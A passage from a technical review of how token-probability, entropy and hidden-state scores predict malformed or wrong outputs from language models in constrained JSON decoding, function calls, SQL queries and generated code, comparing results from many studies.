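| 4B, Korean | 0.504 | 18.8% | 1.000 | 0.0% |

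With plain text, ranking the six combinations by median m gives the same order as ranking them by the share of outputs with no readable answer. This is some of the most direct evidence that m rises with malformed output, although it compares six groups and not individual outputs. The relationship disappears with the chat template, where m is close to 1 almost everywhere but nearly all the outputs are readable.

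This happens because the grammar and the scoring program apply different rules to the same output. The grammar rejects "tool: None" at the first token, while the scoring program searches the text and finds "None". The high m correctly warns of a violation if the application accepts only the bare name, but it is a false alarm if the application searches the text as the scorer does. The checker that defines the allowed tokens therefore has to match the validator that the application uses.

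A value near 1 for almost every prompt is also useless for ranking. Lee therefore ran the main study on plain text, even though the developers of these models document only chat use. So the coefficients and the breakpoint come from a prompt format that few applications would use.

### Writing a draft before the mask

Context can also lower m. Reddy and colleagues first let the model write a free draft of its answer and then generate the required JSON with a mask, keeping the draft in the prompt. The mask permits the same tokens after each prefix as it would without a draft, but the model now tends to give them more probability. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the draft raised both feasible mass (Z) and accuracy for all six models:

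| Model | Z without draft | Z with draft | Correct without draft | Correct with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.46 | 0.82 | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 31.6% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 41.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 27.4% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 46.0% | 57.2% |

The table doesn't support Reddy and colleagues' claim that larger gains in mass coincide with larger gains in accuracy. The 1B model gained 0.36 in mass and 6.0 points in accuracy, while the 3B model gained 0.05 in mass and 11.4 points in accuracy. The correlation between the two gains is about −0.55 across the six models, but that is too few models to establish a negative relationship.

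The draft also gives the model space to solve the problem before it has to write JSON, which could raise accuracy even if the probability on disallowed tokens doesn't change. In four models that Reddy and colleagues examined, a correct draft led to a correct final answer 73% to 84% of the time, and a wrong draft did so at most 3.3% of the time. Extra tokens alone don't explain the gain, because with the same total budget of 900 tokens, the 1B model solved 15.8% of problems with a draft and 6.4% without one.

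Reddy and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.71) between the sum of ln Z over an individual output and whether its answer was correct, but this may mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems. Using the sum to pick the best of several drafts for the same problem is a better test. With five drafts, this method scored 47.0% for the 3B model and 35.2% for the 8B model. With a single draft, the same models scored 43.0% to 46.8% and 33.4% to 35.0% across the paper's runs, so the gain was about four points at most and possibly close to zero. Majority voting did better, at 50.0% and 39.4%.

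The study also has some data on violations. Even with a mask, some outputs broke the schema, and a draft made this less common:

| Model | Schema broken without draft | Schema broken with draft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 0.0% |

A working mask blocks disallowed tokens, so most of these outputs were probably unfinished when they reached the length limit. So mass on disallowed tokens and truncation both fell. This doesn't show that m predicts truncation, because a model that has already solved the problem in a draft may also write shorter JSON.

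### Illegal tokens in a syntactic parser

The share of probability on illegal tokens can differ enormously between similar models. Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, trained models to write the grammatical structure of a sentence as a string of brackets and category labels. Only 66 tokens can appear in such a string, but the models kept the vocabulary of T5, an older language model, with about 32,000 others. For each model, Min and colleagues averaged the probability of these other tokens over every prediction step in 1,000 sentences:

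| Model | Average probability on illegal tokens |
|---|---|
| Full structure, no input, audiobooks | 15.7% |
| Full structure, no input, conversations | 11.7% |
| Brackets without labels | at most 0.001% |
| All others | 0.07% to 1.3% |

The first two models predicted each token from the earlier part of the structure alone, without the words of the sentence or any information about how a speaker had pronounced it.

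A full structure in the audiobook data has about 76 tokens. If m were 15.7% at every step, a sampled output would avoid illegal tokens only about twice in a million attempts. If m were 0.001%, a typical bracket string of 38 tokens would contain an illegal token about once in 2,600 attempts. The probability may be concentrated at a few steps, which would make violations less frequent. Min and colleagues used the models to estimate entropy and report no failure rates for generated structures, so we can't compare these predictions with observed rates.

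Their measure is also a lower bound on m, because it leaves out tokens that are legal elsewhere in a structure but not at the current position, such as a closing bracket when none is open. It counts only tokens that can never appear in a structure.

The parser also shows how a list of the 20 most likely tokens can miss illegal ones. To estimate how much the illegal tokens inflate entropy, Min and colleagues assume that the probability is spread evenly over all 32,000 of them. Each then has a probability of about 0.000005, so the 20 listed tokens could easily all be legal. The lower bound on m would then be zero, although the true value is 0.157. But the listed probabilities would add up to at most 0.843, so an upper bound that includes the missing probability would still reveal the risk. Under the same assumption, the illegal tokens contribute −m ln(m/32,000) = 1.92 nats to the entropy. Entropy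 over the full vocabulary would therefore be high even if all the legal probability were on one token.

### Whether masking lowers accuracy

If masks often turn right answers into wrong ones, a high m could predict wrong answers as well as violations. Estimates of this effect vary. Reddy and colleagues tested six models on MATH500 with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the JSON format, and with that prompt and a mask. Describing the format lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9.4 to 27.6. Lee cites an earlier decomposition in which the format instruction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and the mask by only 1.6.

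Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a mask can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the model's reasoning are fixed and only the final answer remains to be generated. A mask that permits the right answer can't lower that answer's probability, because at each step it divides the probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is never greater than 1. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and the mask removes 20% of the probability at one step in generating it, its probability rises to 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the mask removes nothing at any of those steps, the probability stays the same.

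This result applies to sampling, but greedy decoding has a similar property. If the unmasked greedy output is valid, all its tokens are allowed and each was already the most probable, so the mask leaves the output unchanged. Apart from ties and checker mistakes, a mask can change only greedy outputs that would have broken the format. Whether the mask lowers accuracy then depends on how the scorer treats a correct answer in the wrong format.

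The figures from Reddy and colleagues show how much this matters. Besides scoring answers alone, they report strict scores for a format prompt without a mask, where an output counts only if both its answer and its format are right. On MATH500:

| Model | Format prompt, answer only | Format prompt, answer and format | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
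| 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Accuracy with the mask is much lower than in the first column, but differs from the second by only −0.4 to +3.4 points. Most of the apparent loss seems to come from outputs that were correct but malformed without the mask, and well-formed but wrong with it. Masking would therefore greatly reduce accuracy for an application that can extract answers from free text. An application that rejects every malformed output would lose almost no accuracy, but it would have to check more carefully for errors because its validator would no longer catch them.

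The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the mask beat the format prompt's strict score for five models but fell 4.7 points below it for the 14B model. The mask shouldn't score lower if the prompts are identical, decoding is greedy and the checker is correct, so some other condition probably differed.

The broken answers in Lee's study are consistent with this account. The scorer gave credit for "None" inside a longer sentence, but the grammar would have rejected that sentence, so the mask could break an answer that the scorer had counted as right.

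Nguyen and colleagues held the reasoning fixed in their experiments. One model reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of four names, and a second model wrote the final answer from that text, with or without a mask on disallowed tokens. Across six models, the mask raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points for JSON answers and by 2.8 to 5.8 points for plain text. The mask also required exactly four letters, which ruled out some wrong answers. Rules of this kind gave more consistent gains than enforcing the format alone, and the largest reported gain was 17.4%.

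Reddy and colleagues found the opposite when they tightened a rule. Requiring GSM8K answers to be integers instead of strings lowered masked accuracy by 3.4 points for the 1.5B model and 18.6 points for the 3B model. The second figure is doubtful because it starts from 81.58%, which the main results list for the 7B model. They list 73.24% for the 3B model, which would make the loss about 10 points. The correct answers are all integers, so a stricter mask alone shouldn't lower accuracy if the preceding steps are the same. The prompts may have differed, or the scorer may have been more lenient with strings.

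The argument no longer holds if the mask also covers the reasoning, because the mask can then change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that masking the reasoning can help or hurt. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B by 6.6% on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

The effect of a mask also depends on the type of model. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models and found that base models, which have learned only to continue text, often benefited from a mask. Models trained to follow instructions often lost accuracy on generation tasks but not on classification. Schall and de Melo attribute the loss to masks that force a model to write structured text, to which it assigns a lower probability than its usual prose. A high m indicates this mismatch between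 the mask and the model's usual output.

A mask can do no harm compared with rejecting malformed outputs and still produce the right answer less often than retrying until an output is valid. In the earlier two-letter example, where only AA is forbidden, suppose the right answer is BA. Its probability is 0.25 with or without a mask, but retrying without a mask raises it to one third. This is because retrying shares AA's probability among the three valid strings, while the mask gives all of it to AB.

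### Testing the mass against violations

These experiments relate m to broken right answers, correct answers under a mask, or the average failure rates of groups. They don't test whether an individual unmasked output with a higher m is more likely to violate the specification.

Such a test needs the value of m at each step of an unmasked output and the validator's result for the finished text. It should use only the steps before the first disallowed token, because m is 1 at every later step and including those steps would make the prediction look perfect. Sampling several outputs per prompt would show whether m can distinguish valid from invalid outputs for the same prompt or only identifies difficult prompts.

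A first version of the experiment could use Lee's released records. The condition that stops at a line break contains 12,000 outputs with m recorded for the first token, and these would be simple to check against the eleven permitted strings. But the records come from greedy decoding, so the top token already shows whether the first token breaks the rule. So the only outputs for which m could add information beyond a check of the first token are those that begin with an allowed token and fail later.

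## Tests of token-probability scores on function calls

Researchers have run such output-by-output tests on function calls. A model reads a request and a list of functions and writes a call, and the researchers compute a risk score from the probabilities of the call's tokens. They base the score on entropy or the probabilities of the chosen tokens, not on invalid-token mass. Most of the tests count any wrong call as a failure, even one that meets the specification.

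### A benchmark of single calls

Ye and colleagues built their test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public collection of requests with reference answers. The 400 Simple requests each come with one function and need one call. The 200 Multiple requests each come with several functions, only one of which is right. The 200 Parallel requests each need several calls to one function, and the 200 Parallel-Multiple requests each need several calls and also come with functions they don't need. In a fifth group, Irrelevance, the only function provided can't fulfill the request, so the model should make no call.

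Eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters answered by greedy decoding. A program parsed each call and compared its function and arguments with the reference. The single-output scores were the sum, the average and the maximum of −ln p over the tokens. The main alternative was semantic entropy, which needs more samples. The model writes ten further outputs at temperature 1, a program groups the identical ones, and the score is the entropy of the probabilities of the groups. Output length served as a check. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight models:

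| Requests | Sum | Average | Least likely token | Ten samples | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| All four combined | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| All four and Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

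The standard error for a single model is typically 0.025 on the four groups combined and about 0.05 on each group alone, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

The combined rows matter most in practice, because an operator would normally set one threshold for all requests. The average score has a lower AUROC on the four groups together than on any one of them, probably because it ignores length. Requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and fail more often, and length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.61 on the mixture. As with the long sentences in Zhang's study, part of a score's success can come from separating hard inputs from easy ones.

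For the last row, Ye and colleagues kept only the Irrelevance requests for which the model made a call anyway (between 37 and 215 of the 240, depending on the model), because a correct refusal contains no call to score. All of these calls count as wrong.

### Why extra samples add little

In open question answering, semantic entropy works well because an unsure model gives different answers when asked repeatedly. Function calls leave much less room for variation because the prompt names the functions and parameters. The average token probability was 0.97 on the four groups combined, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of open factual questions. The samples also formed fewer clusters, an average of 3.4 compared with 6.4 on Natural Questions.

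In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to look up events in French history and the prices of two sculptures by Auguste Rodin. The last of its three calls, for *The Kiss*, included the argument `year=1882`, but the price function accepts only the sculpture and the artist.

Fewer than five tokens in this output had a probability noticeably below 1, and they included the tokens connected with the mistake. The main alternative to `year` was `specific`, which was much less likely and would also have been wrong. Another uncertain token opened a list of strings, where the model could use double or single quotation marks. When the model generated the output again at temperature 1, it therefore repeated the mistake every time and varied only the quotation marks. Exact string matching counts that variation as uncertainty about the answer, while comparing the parsed calls shows no disagreement.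 The sum of −ln p rises a little at the mistake, but it also rises at the harmless quotation mark.

Grouping samples by their parsed structure raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74 on the four groups combined, and sampling at temperature 1.5 added another 0.04. This matched the best single-output score but required ten extra outputs from the model. In paired tests across the eight models, the sum was significantly better than semantic entropy with structural grouping at temperature 1 only when the data included Irrelevance requests.

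The example is also a violation if the specification forbids undeclared parameters, as an ordinary Python function does. Both declared parameters already had values, so a strict checker would have rejected `year`, or even the comma before it. Almost all the probability at `year` was on disallowed tokens, so m was close to 1 although the entropy was low.

### Scoring only the tokens that carry a decision

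Since the choice of quotation mark is irrelevant, Ye and colleagues tried leaving such tokens out. Their "semantically meaningful" tokens are those that decide

- whether to make a call, and how many;
- which function to call;
- which parameters to include, and how many;
- what value each parameter takes.

The score excludes all other tokens, including equals signs and the rest of a name once its first token has determined which name it is. A short set of rules identifies the meaningful tokens from the output alone. Each output format needs its own rules. For Ministral, which writes calls as JSON, the rules keep about 54% of the tokens.

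With this restriction, the mean AUROC of the sum rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on the four groups combined, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. The median change across the eight models was 0.000, and none of the ten combinations of groups showed a significant difference.

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar score for database queries, which separates critical tokens from the rest. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested a narrower score, the log-probability of the function name alone, on the Berkeley benchmark. For Gemma 3 4B, it predicted wrong calls no better than chance.

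The restriction may even make violations harder to predict, because it removes tokens that the syntax requires, and uncertainty at those positions is the best sign of a violation. A score for predicting broken calls would do nearly the opposite, keeping those tokens and dropping the ones where the model chooses freely among valid values.

### Calibration and the gain from abstaining

The three single-output scores also convert into probabilities. The exponential of minus the sum is the probability of the entire output, the exponential of minus the maximum is the probability of the least likely token, and the exponential of minus the average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an output with 39 tokens of probability 0.999 and one of probability 0.6, these values are 0.58, 0.60 and 0.99.

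Ye and colleagues compared these probabilities with the share of correct calls. They used a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which avoids sudden jumps at the boundaries between groups of forecasts. Lower is better:

| Score | All tokens | Meaningful tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| Sum | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The average was the worst calibrated score. It is far too high, because typical token probabilities are around 0.97 while fewer than 90% of the calls are correct. The sum gives too low a probability, because adding log probabilities multiplies many numbers below 1, and some of the lost probability belongs to equally correct outputs, such as the same call with different quotation marks. Leaving out the tokens that involve no decision removes some of this loss, which fits the improvement in the table.

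The best-calibrated score is thus not the one that ranks calls best. A conversion such as Platt scaling can correct a score's probabilities without changing its ranking, so poor calibration matters mainly when someone uses the raw numbers, for instance by treating an output probability of 0.6 as a 40% risk of a wrong call.

For an operator, the practical question is how much accuracy improves if the system declines to run the riskiest calls. Using the sum over meaningful tokens, the results for withholding the riskiest 30% were:

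| Requests | Accuracy of all calls | Accuracy of the remaining 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | just under 92% | 96% |
| Multiple | 90% | 95% |
| Parallel | 84% | 90% |
| Parallel-Multiple | 79% | 86% |

When the data included Irrelevance requests, accuracy rose by about ten points.

These gains are useful, but they require withholding many correct calls. Of 100 Parallel-Multiple calls, 21 are wrong. Withholding the 30 with the highest risk scores stops about 11 wrong calls and 19 right ones, leaving about ten wrong calls among the other 70. Withholding 30 at random would stop about six wrong calls. Even among the tenth of Parallel-Multiple calls with the lowest risk scores, 7% were wrong.

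### The broken calls that the study left out

All of these results exclude outputs that the Python interpreter couldn't parse. Ye and colleagues reason that a broken call never runs, so it can't transfer money or delete data, and stopping it doesn't require a risk score. That makes sense for preventing harmful actions, but it means the study's AUROC values measure how well the scores predict wrong calls, not how well they predict syntax violations.

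On average, 3.4% of outputs were unparsable. Gemma 3 4B produced 168 of the 273 across the eight models. The paper's appendix puts these outputs back and counts them as incorrect. The ranking of the scoring methods hardly changes (the rank correlation is 0.94), and the sum still ranks the same relative to the entropy-based methods. The appendix doesn't give a separate AUROC for the unparsable outputs, so it's unclear whether they had high or low risk scores.

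The missing figure could be large or small. About 13% of the parsed calls were wrong, so the unparsable outputs would make up roughly a fifth of all failures. The sum's AUROC for all failures together would fall from 0.76 to about 0.6 if it always ranked the unparsable outputs below the correct calls, and rise to about 0.8 if it always ranked them above. A high correlation between rankings of methods is compatible with either result.

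The study's data include some calls that violate the specification. A call with an undeclared parameter, a missing required parameter or a value of the wrong type can still be valid Python, so it stays in the data and counts as wrong. The study pools these calls with those that only have a wrong value.

### Tests that include violations

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 750 requests from the same leaderboard, including some for Java and JavaScript functions, and kept the unparsable outputs. They further analysed nine models with about 8 billion parameters and four with 70 billion. About half of these models' errors were violations: syntax errors, wrong types, missing parameters or invented names. Nearly all the rest were wrong values, and a few were unnecessary calls.

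The baseline score was the perplexity of the call, which ranks outputs in the same order as the average of −ln p. Its mean AUROC was 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones. The results for the smaller models had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the score may have been no better than chance for some of them.

One comparison comes closer to isolating schema violations. Its failures were wrong types, invented names and unnecessary calls, and judging by the reported error rates, about 83% of them in the smaller models were violations. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.61 for these models, which is weak evidence that average token probability helps to predict schema violations, at least in models of this size.

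Even the larger models' AUROC of 0.80 may partly reflect the mix of requests. Java and JavaScript make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for most of some models' errors, including 48 of watt-tool-70B's 66. Flagging every Java and JavaScript request without looking at the output would give an AUROC of about 0.74 for the four larger models and 0.72 for the nine smaller ones. For the smaller models, programming language therefore predicts failure better than perplexity does. Separate results for each language would show how much of the larger models' 0.80 remains without this effect.

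Yeats and colleagues were mainly interested in linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally at each token. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. They read the last token of a finished call, so they can stop the call from running but can't reduce the number of tokens used to write it. They could also have learned to recognise the programming language.

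Results are similar for calls made in sequence. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks such as banking or booking travel, sometimes while an attacker feeds it false instructions. A step counts as wrong if its calls differ from the reference in number, order, function or arguments, or break the schema. Without an attack, the mean entropy of the call's tokens predicted wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.72 for GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-14B. Under three kinds of attack, the AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.82.

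The mean log-probability of the same tokens was always within 0.014 of entropy, so the two signals were practically interchangeable here. Both beat a score based on agreement between four outputs in 11 of 12 comparisons, which supports Ye and colleagues' finding that extra samples add little.

In 311 of the 4,147 steps, the model failed to make a required call. The comparison leaves these steps out because they have no call tokens. A plain-text reply also breaks a specification that requires a call. A score computed only over call tokens can't detect this violation, but invalid-token mass at the first token could.

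### Calls to tools that don't fit the request

A function call can follow its schema even when the model should not have made it, and neither a validator nor m would catch such a call. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 4B had to find the area of a triangle, but the only available tool calculated body-mass index. The model called the tool and passed the triangle's height as a person's height.

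Token probabilities catch only some of these calls. The entropy of the triangle call was higher than that of 89% of calls that did need a tool, but a threshold that blocks only 5% of needed calls would have let it through. T-Lens adds two measurements from the hidden state just before the answer. One reflects uncertainty, and the other reflects whether the tool applies to the request. Both come from directions in the hidden state that Malagnino and colleagues derive from pairs of opposite words, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", without any labelled examples of bad calls. The final score is

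s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)

where u is the uncertainty measurement, a is the applicability measurement and e is the mean token entropy. The function z subtracts the mean of each quantity and divides by its standard deviation, both taken from calls that needed a tool.

Malagnino and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and calling mode on the Berkeley benchmark, using only calls that a parser could read. They also tested six models on each of two other benchmarks. They set every threshold to block 5% of needed calls, then measured the share of unsuitable calls that each score blocked. Random blocking at the same rate would block 5% of unsuitable calls.

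| Score | Berkeley | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 52.2% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Mean token entropy | 34.9% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Average log-probability | 21.0% | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Summed negative log-likelihood | 20.6% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| Asking the model if its call is right | 37.2% | 19.2% | 34.7% |

On MetaTool, entropy was barely better than random blocking, so most of those unsuitable calls did not have noticeably high entropy. The RelyToolBench figures rest on few cases, since most of the models called an unsuitable tool only 6 to 11 times. Llama 3.1 8B did so 68 times and accounts for much of T-Lens's lead.

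The summed score looks much worse here than in Ye and colleagues' study, with an AUROC of 0.685 on the Berkeley benchmark, but the two studies measure different things. Malagnino and colleagues count a needed call with wrong arguments as one to let through, so flagging wrong arguments lowers a score's AUROC. Entropy's advantage over the sum is also hard to interpret, because they averaged entropy over the model's reasoning, when there was any, but computed the sum from the call alone.

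Thresholds set on one kind of request blocked too many needed calls when applied to another. Malagnino and colleagues set thresholds on requests written by experts, expecting them to block 5% of needed calls. On requests from real users, the entropy threshold blocked 15.5% of needed calls and the T-Lens threshold blocked 18.8%. Both still blocked most of the unsuitable calls.

### Database queries

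Token probabilities predict errors less well in SQL, where whether a query is correct can depend on what the question means. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested five models on LiveSQLBench, and most of the token-probability scores had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.71. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probability of the whole query predicted errors at close to chance level. Among scores computed from a single output, the best used only the most uncertain token, whereas Ye and colleagues found that the sum over tokens worked best for function calls.

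In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o mini write eight queries for each of 800 questions and scored the most common one, which was correct for 45% of the questions. In predicting correctness, the mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.669 and agreement among the eight queries had 0.675, a difference well within the margin of error. Language models that read the question and judged the query did better, with AUROCs from 0.72 for GPT-4o mini judging its own queries to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

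Richardson also tried predicting correctness from whether the query ran and returned any rows, which is partly a check of validity. This gave an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. A query that fails to run can't be correct, so either such failures were rare or correct queries with empty results offset them. If failures were rare, the AUROC of 0.669 for log-probability comes almost entirely from ranking valid queries by whether they gave the right result, and it doesn't show how well the same score would find queries that fail to run.

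## Tests of entropy spikes in code and prose

A score for a finished function call or query can show that the output is risky, but not where it went wrong. A monitor that interrupts or repairs an output during generation needs that location, and a sudden rise in token entropy is the signal usually proposed for finding it.

Most tests of entropy spikes look for wrong content, such as a false statement or a wrong answer to a maths problem. Several studies of code also count programs that don't parse, but group them with programs that run and fail their tests. None reports how well a spike predicts format violations separately from other errors, so the evidence on violations is indirect.

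### What counts as a spike

Researchers define spikes in several ways. *EDIS* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, counts every step at which entropy changes by more than 0.7, up or down. *Rethinking in Spikes* (2026) counts a rise in entropy that exceeds a local mean by more than one standard deviation. *Code Is More Than Text* sets no threshold and scores a program by its highest entropy or the mean of its K highest values.

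These definitions can give different results. The table compares them on four tokens of nearly fixed text, such as JSON punctuation, and four tokens of free text. The moving reference is the mean of the two previous changes plus their standard deviation.

| Definition | Entropies 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.70 | Entropies 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| Mean of the two highest | 0.375 | 2.25 |
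| Change of more than 0.7 | no spike | no spike |
| Rise above the moving reference | spike at the fourth token | no spike |

The free text looks riskier on the first two scores, though ordinary word choice could explain its entropy. Only the moving reference detects the unusual step in the fixed text. A moving reference suits structured output, where punctuation is nearly certain but descriptions vary, but it would also flag a meaningless rise from 0.001 to 0.01.

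Wrong outputs contain more spikes. In *EDIS*, correct solutions by Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 37 spikes and incorrect ones 134. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 49 and 82. The difference is about one standard deviation for both models, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.76 if the counts were normally distributed. But the counts are not adjusted for length, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a spike whether or not it is wrong.

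*TRACE* (2026) gives some evidence that spikes help predict errors beyond what an average can. Among answers with similar average risk, those with stronger local spikes were wrong more often.

*Rethinking in Spikes* reports that about 80% of hallucinated tokens lie in spike regions. The significance of that figure depends on how many correct tokens also lie there. The study uses diffusion models, which fill in many positions over repeated passes instead of generating text from left to right. It averages entropy over all the positions still empty, so a spike marks a pass rather than a particular token.

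### Sparse scores for programs

*Code Is More Than Text* compares mean entropy with sparse scores, which use only a program's most uncertain tokens, on 2,664 Python problems: 2,000 from APPS, a collection of competition problems, and 664 shorter ones from HumanEval and MBPP. Five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test. The table gives the AUROC for each score, averaged over the four test sets (APPS supplies two):

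| Model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | Mean of five highest | Agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.689 |
| Devstral Small | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.669 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.655 | 0.680 |

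The mean token probability did no better than mean entropy, with an average of 0.561.

Averaging entropy over the whole program seems to hide useful information. But the highest single-token entropy barely beats the mean as a predictor, which suggests that failures don't usually come from one decisive token that also has the highest entropy. Most of the gain comes from combining several uncertain tokens. Performance rises until K, the number of tokens combined, reaches 5 and then levels off.

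The gain also depends heavily on the problem set. Across the five models, the top-five score averages about 0.70 on APPS, 0.63 on HumanEval and 0.60 on MBPP. The score may partly measure program length, since a longer program has more tokens from which to draw five high entropies, and the comparison has no length baseline. Scores can also differ widely between similar models. On the introductory APPS problems, the score is 0.813 for Qwen3-14B but only 0.573 for Qwen3-32B, although the models solve 57% and 59% of the problems. Some of the HumanEval figures are mostly noise, since Qwen3-Coder-30B failed only nine of those problems.

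Judging by the reported pass rates, about 7,150 of the 13,320 programs failed. The study doesn't report how many had syntax errors and how many ran but failed a test. Programs cut off at the 1,024-token limit would also count as failures. Most of the failures were probably due to wrong content. If so, the AUROC values are weak evidence about predicting syntax errors.

Comparing code with comments helps to separate uncertainty about content from uncertainty about form. For Qwen3-14B, the top-five score had an AUROC of 0.716 on code tokens alone and 0.375 on comments alone, so programs with uncertain comments were more likely to be correct. Python accepts almost any text in a comment, so entropy there is nearly all uncertainty among allowed tokens. Even so, leaving out the comments lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.728 to 0.716.

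### Programs that are wrong without a spike

Results for smaller models are less favourable. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, computed 17 uncertainty scores for programs written by four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more thorough tests. The best score for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and different scores were best for different combinations.

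Even the least probable tokens in failing programs often had high probabilities. In one example, two programs for the same task had similar average token probabilities, although the correct one compared every pair of elements and the wrong one compared only neighbours. Both are ordinary code, so a model can assign high probability to either.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also measured entropy at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, this gave an AUROC of 0.70, as good as any score they computed from the program itself. For most other combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62. Since no code existed yet, this entropy can't have located a mistake, so it must reflect how hard or unclear the problem is.

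Sampling more programs from the same model doesn't always expose a confident mistake. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew six programs per problem from each of two models and looked at problems with at least three wrong programs. In 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B, at least five of the six programs behaved identically and wrongly. When three of the six programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%. They excluded programs with syntax errors, because a compiler finds those, so their results concern only wrong content.

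### Finding the tokens that need repair

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) tests whether the uncertain tokens in a program are the faulty ones, which an AUROC for the whole program doesn't show. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs at temperature zero. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models looked for the smallest change that made it pass, and the tokens they changed were labeled faulty. In one case the only faulty token was a `>=` on the third line.

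The probability of the chosen token distinguished changed tokens from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Qwen. Probes trained on hidden states reached 0.74 to 0.79, so the programs contained information about where the faults were, but token probability captured little of it. The probes did much worse on programs from sources missing from the training data.

The labels are imperfect. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the repairs to GPT-4o's programs replaced 46% of the tokens on average, so they were closer to rewrites than to fixes of a specific fault. On HumanEval+ the repairs were small, averaging 7.5 tokens. The AUROC there was somewhat higher for GPT-4o (0.66) but still at chance for Qwen (0.51).

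*AdaDec* (2025) finds a strong link between entropy and the 46 decoding steps at which HumanEval programs first departed from a correct solution. Gros and Devanbu's result may differ because they mark every token that has to change, including those that follow from an earlier mistake, while *AdaDec* marks one step per program. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trains predictors that read only the hidden states of high-entropy tokens, but they never beat the best probe on a single token.

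### The first wrong token and those after it

In prose, a token's position within a mistake matters a great deal. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked unsupported passages. They recomputed the token distributions for four older models, three from the Llama 2 family and Mistral 7B, each with 1,395 to 1,953 marked passages. They then compared tokens at each position in the passages (first, second, and so on) with tokens outside them.

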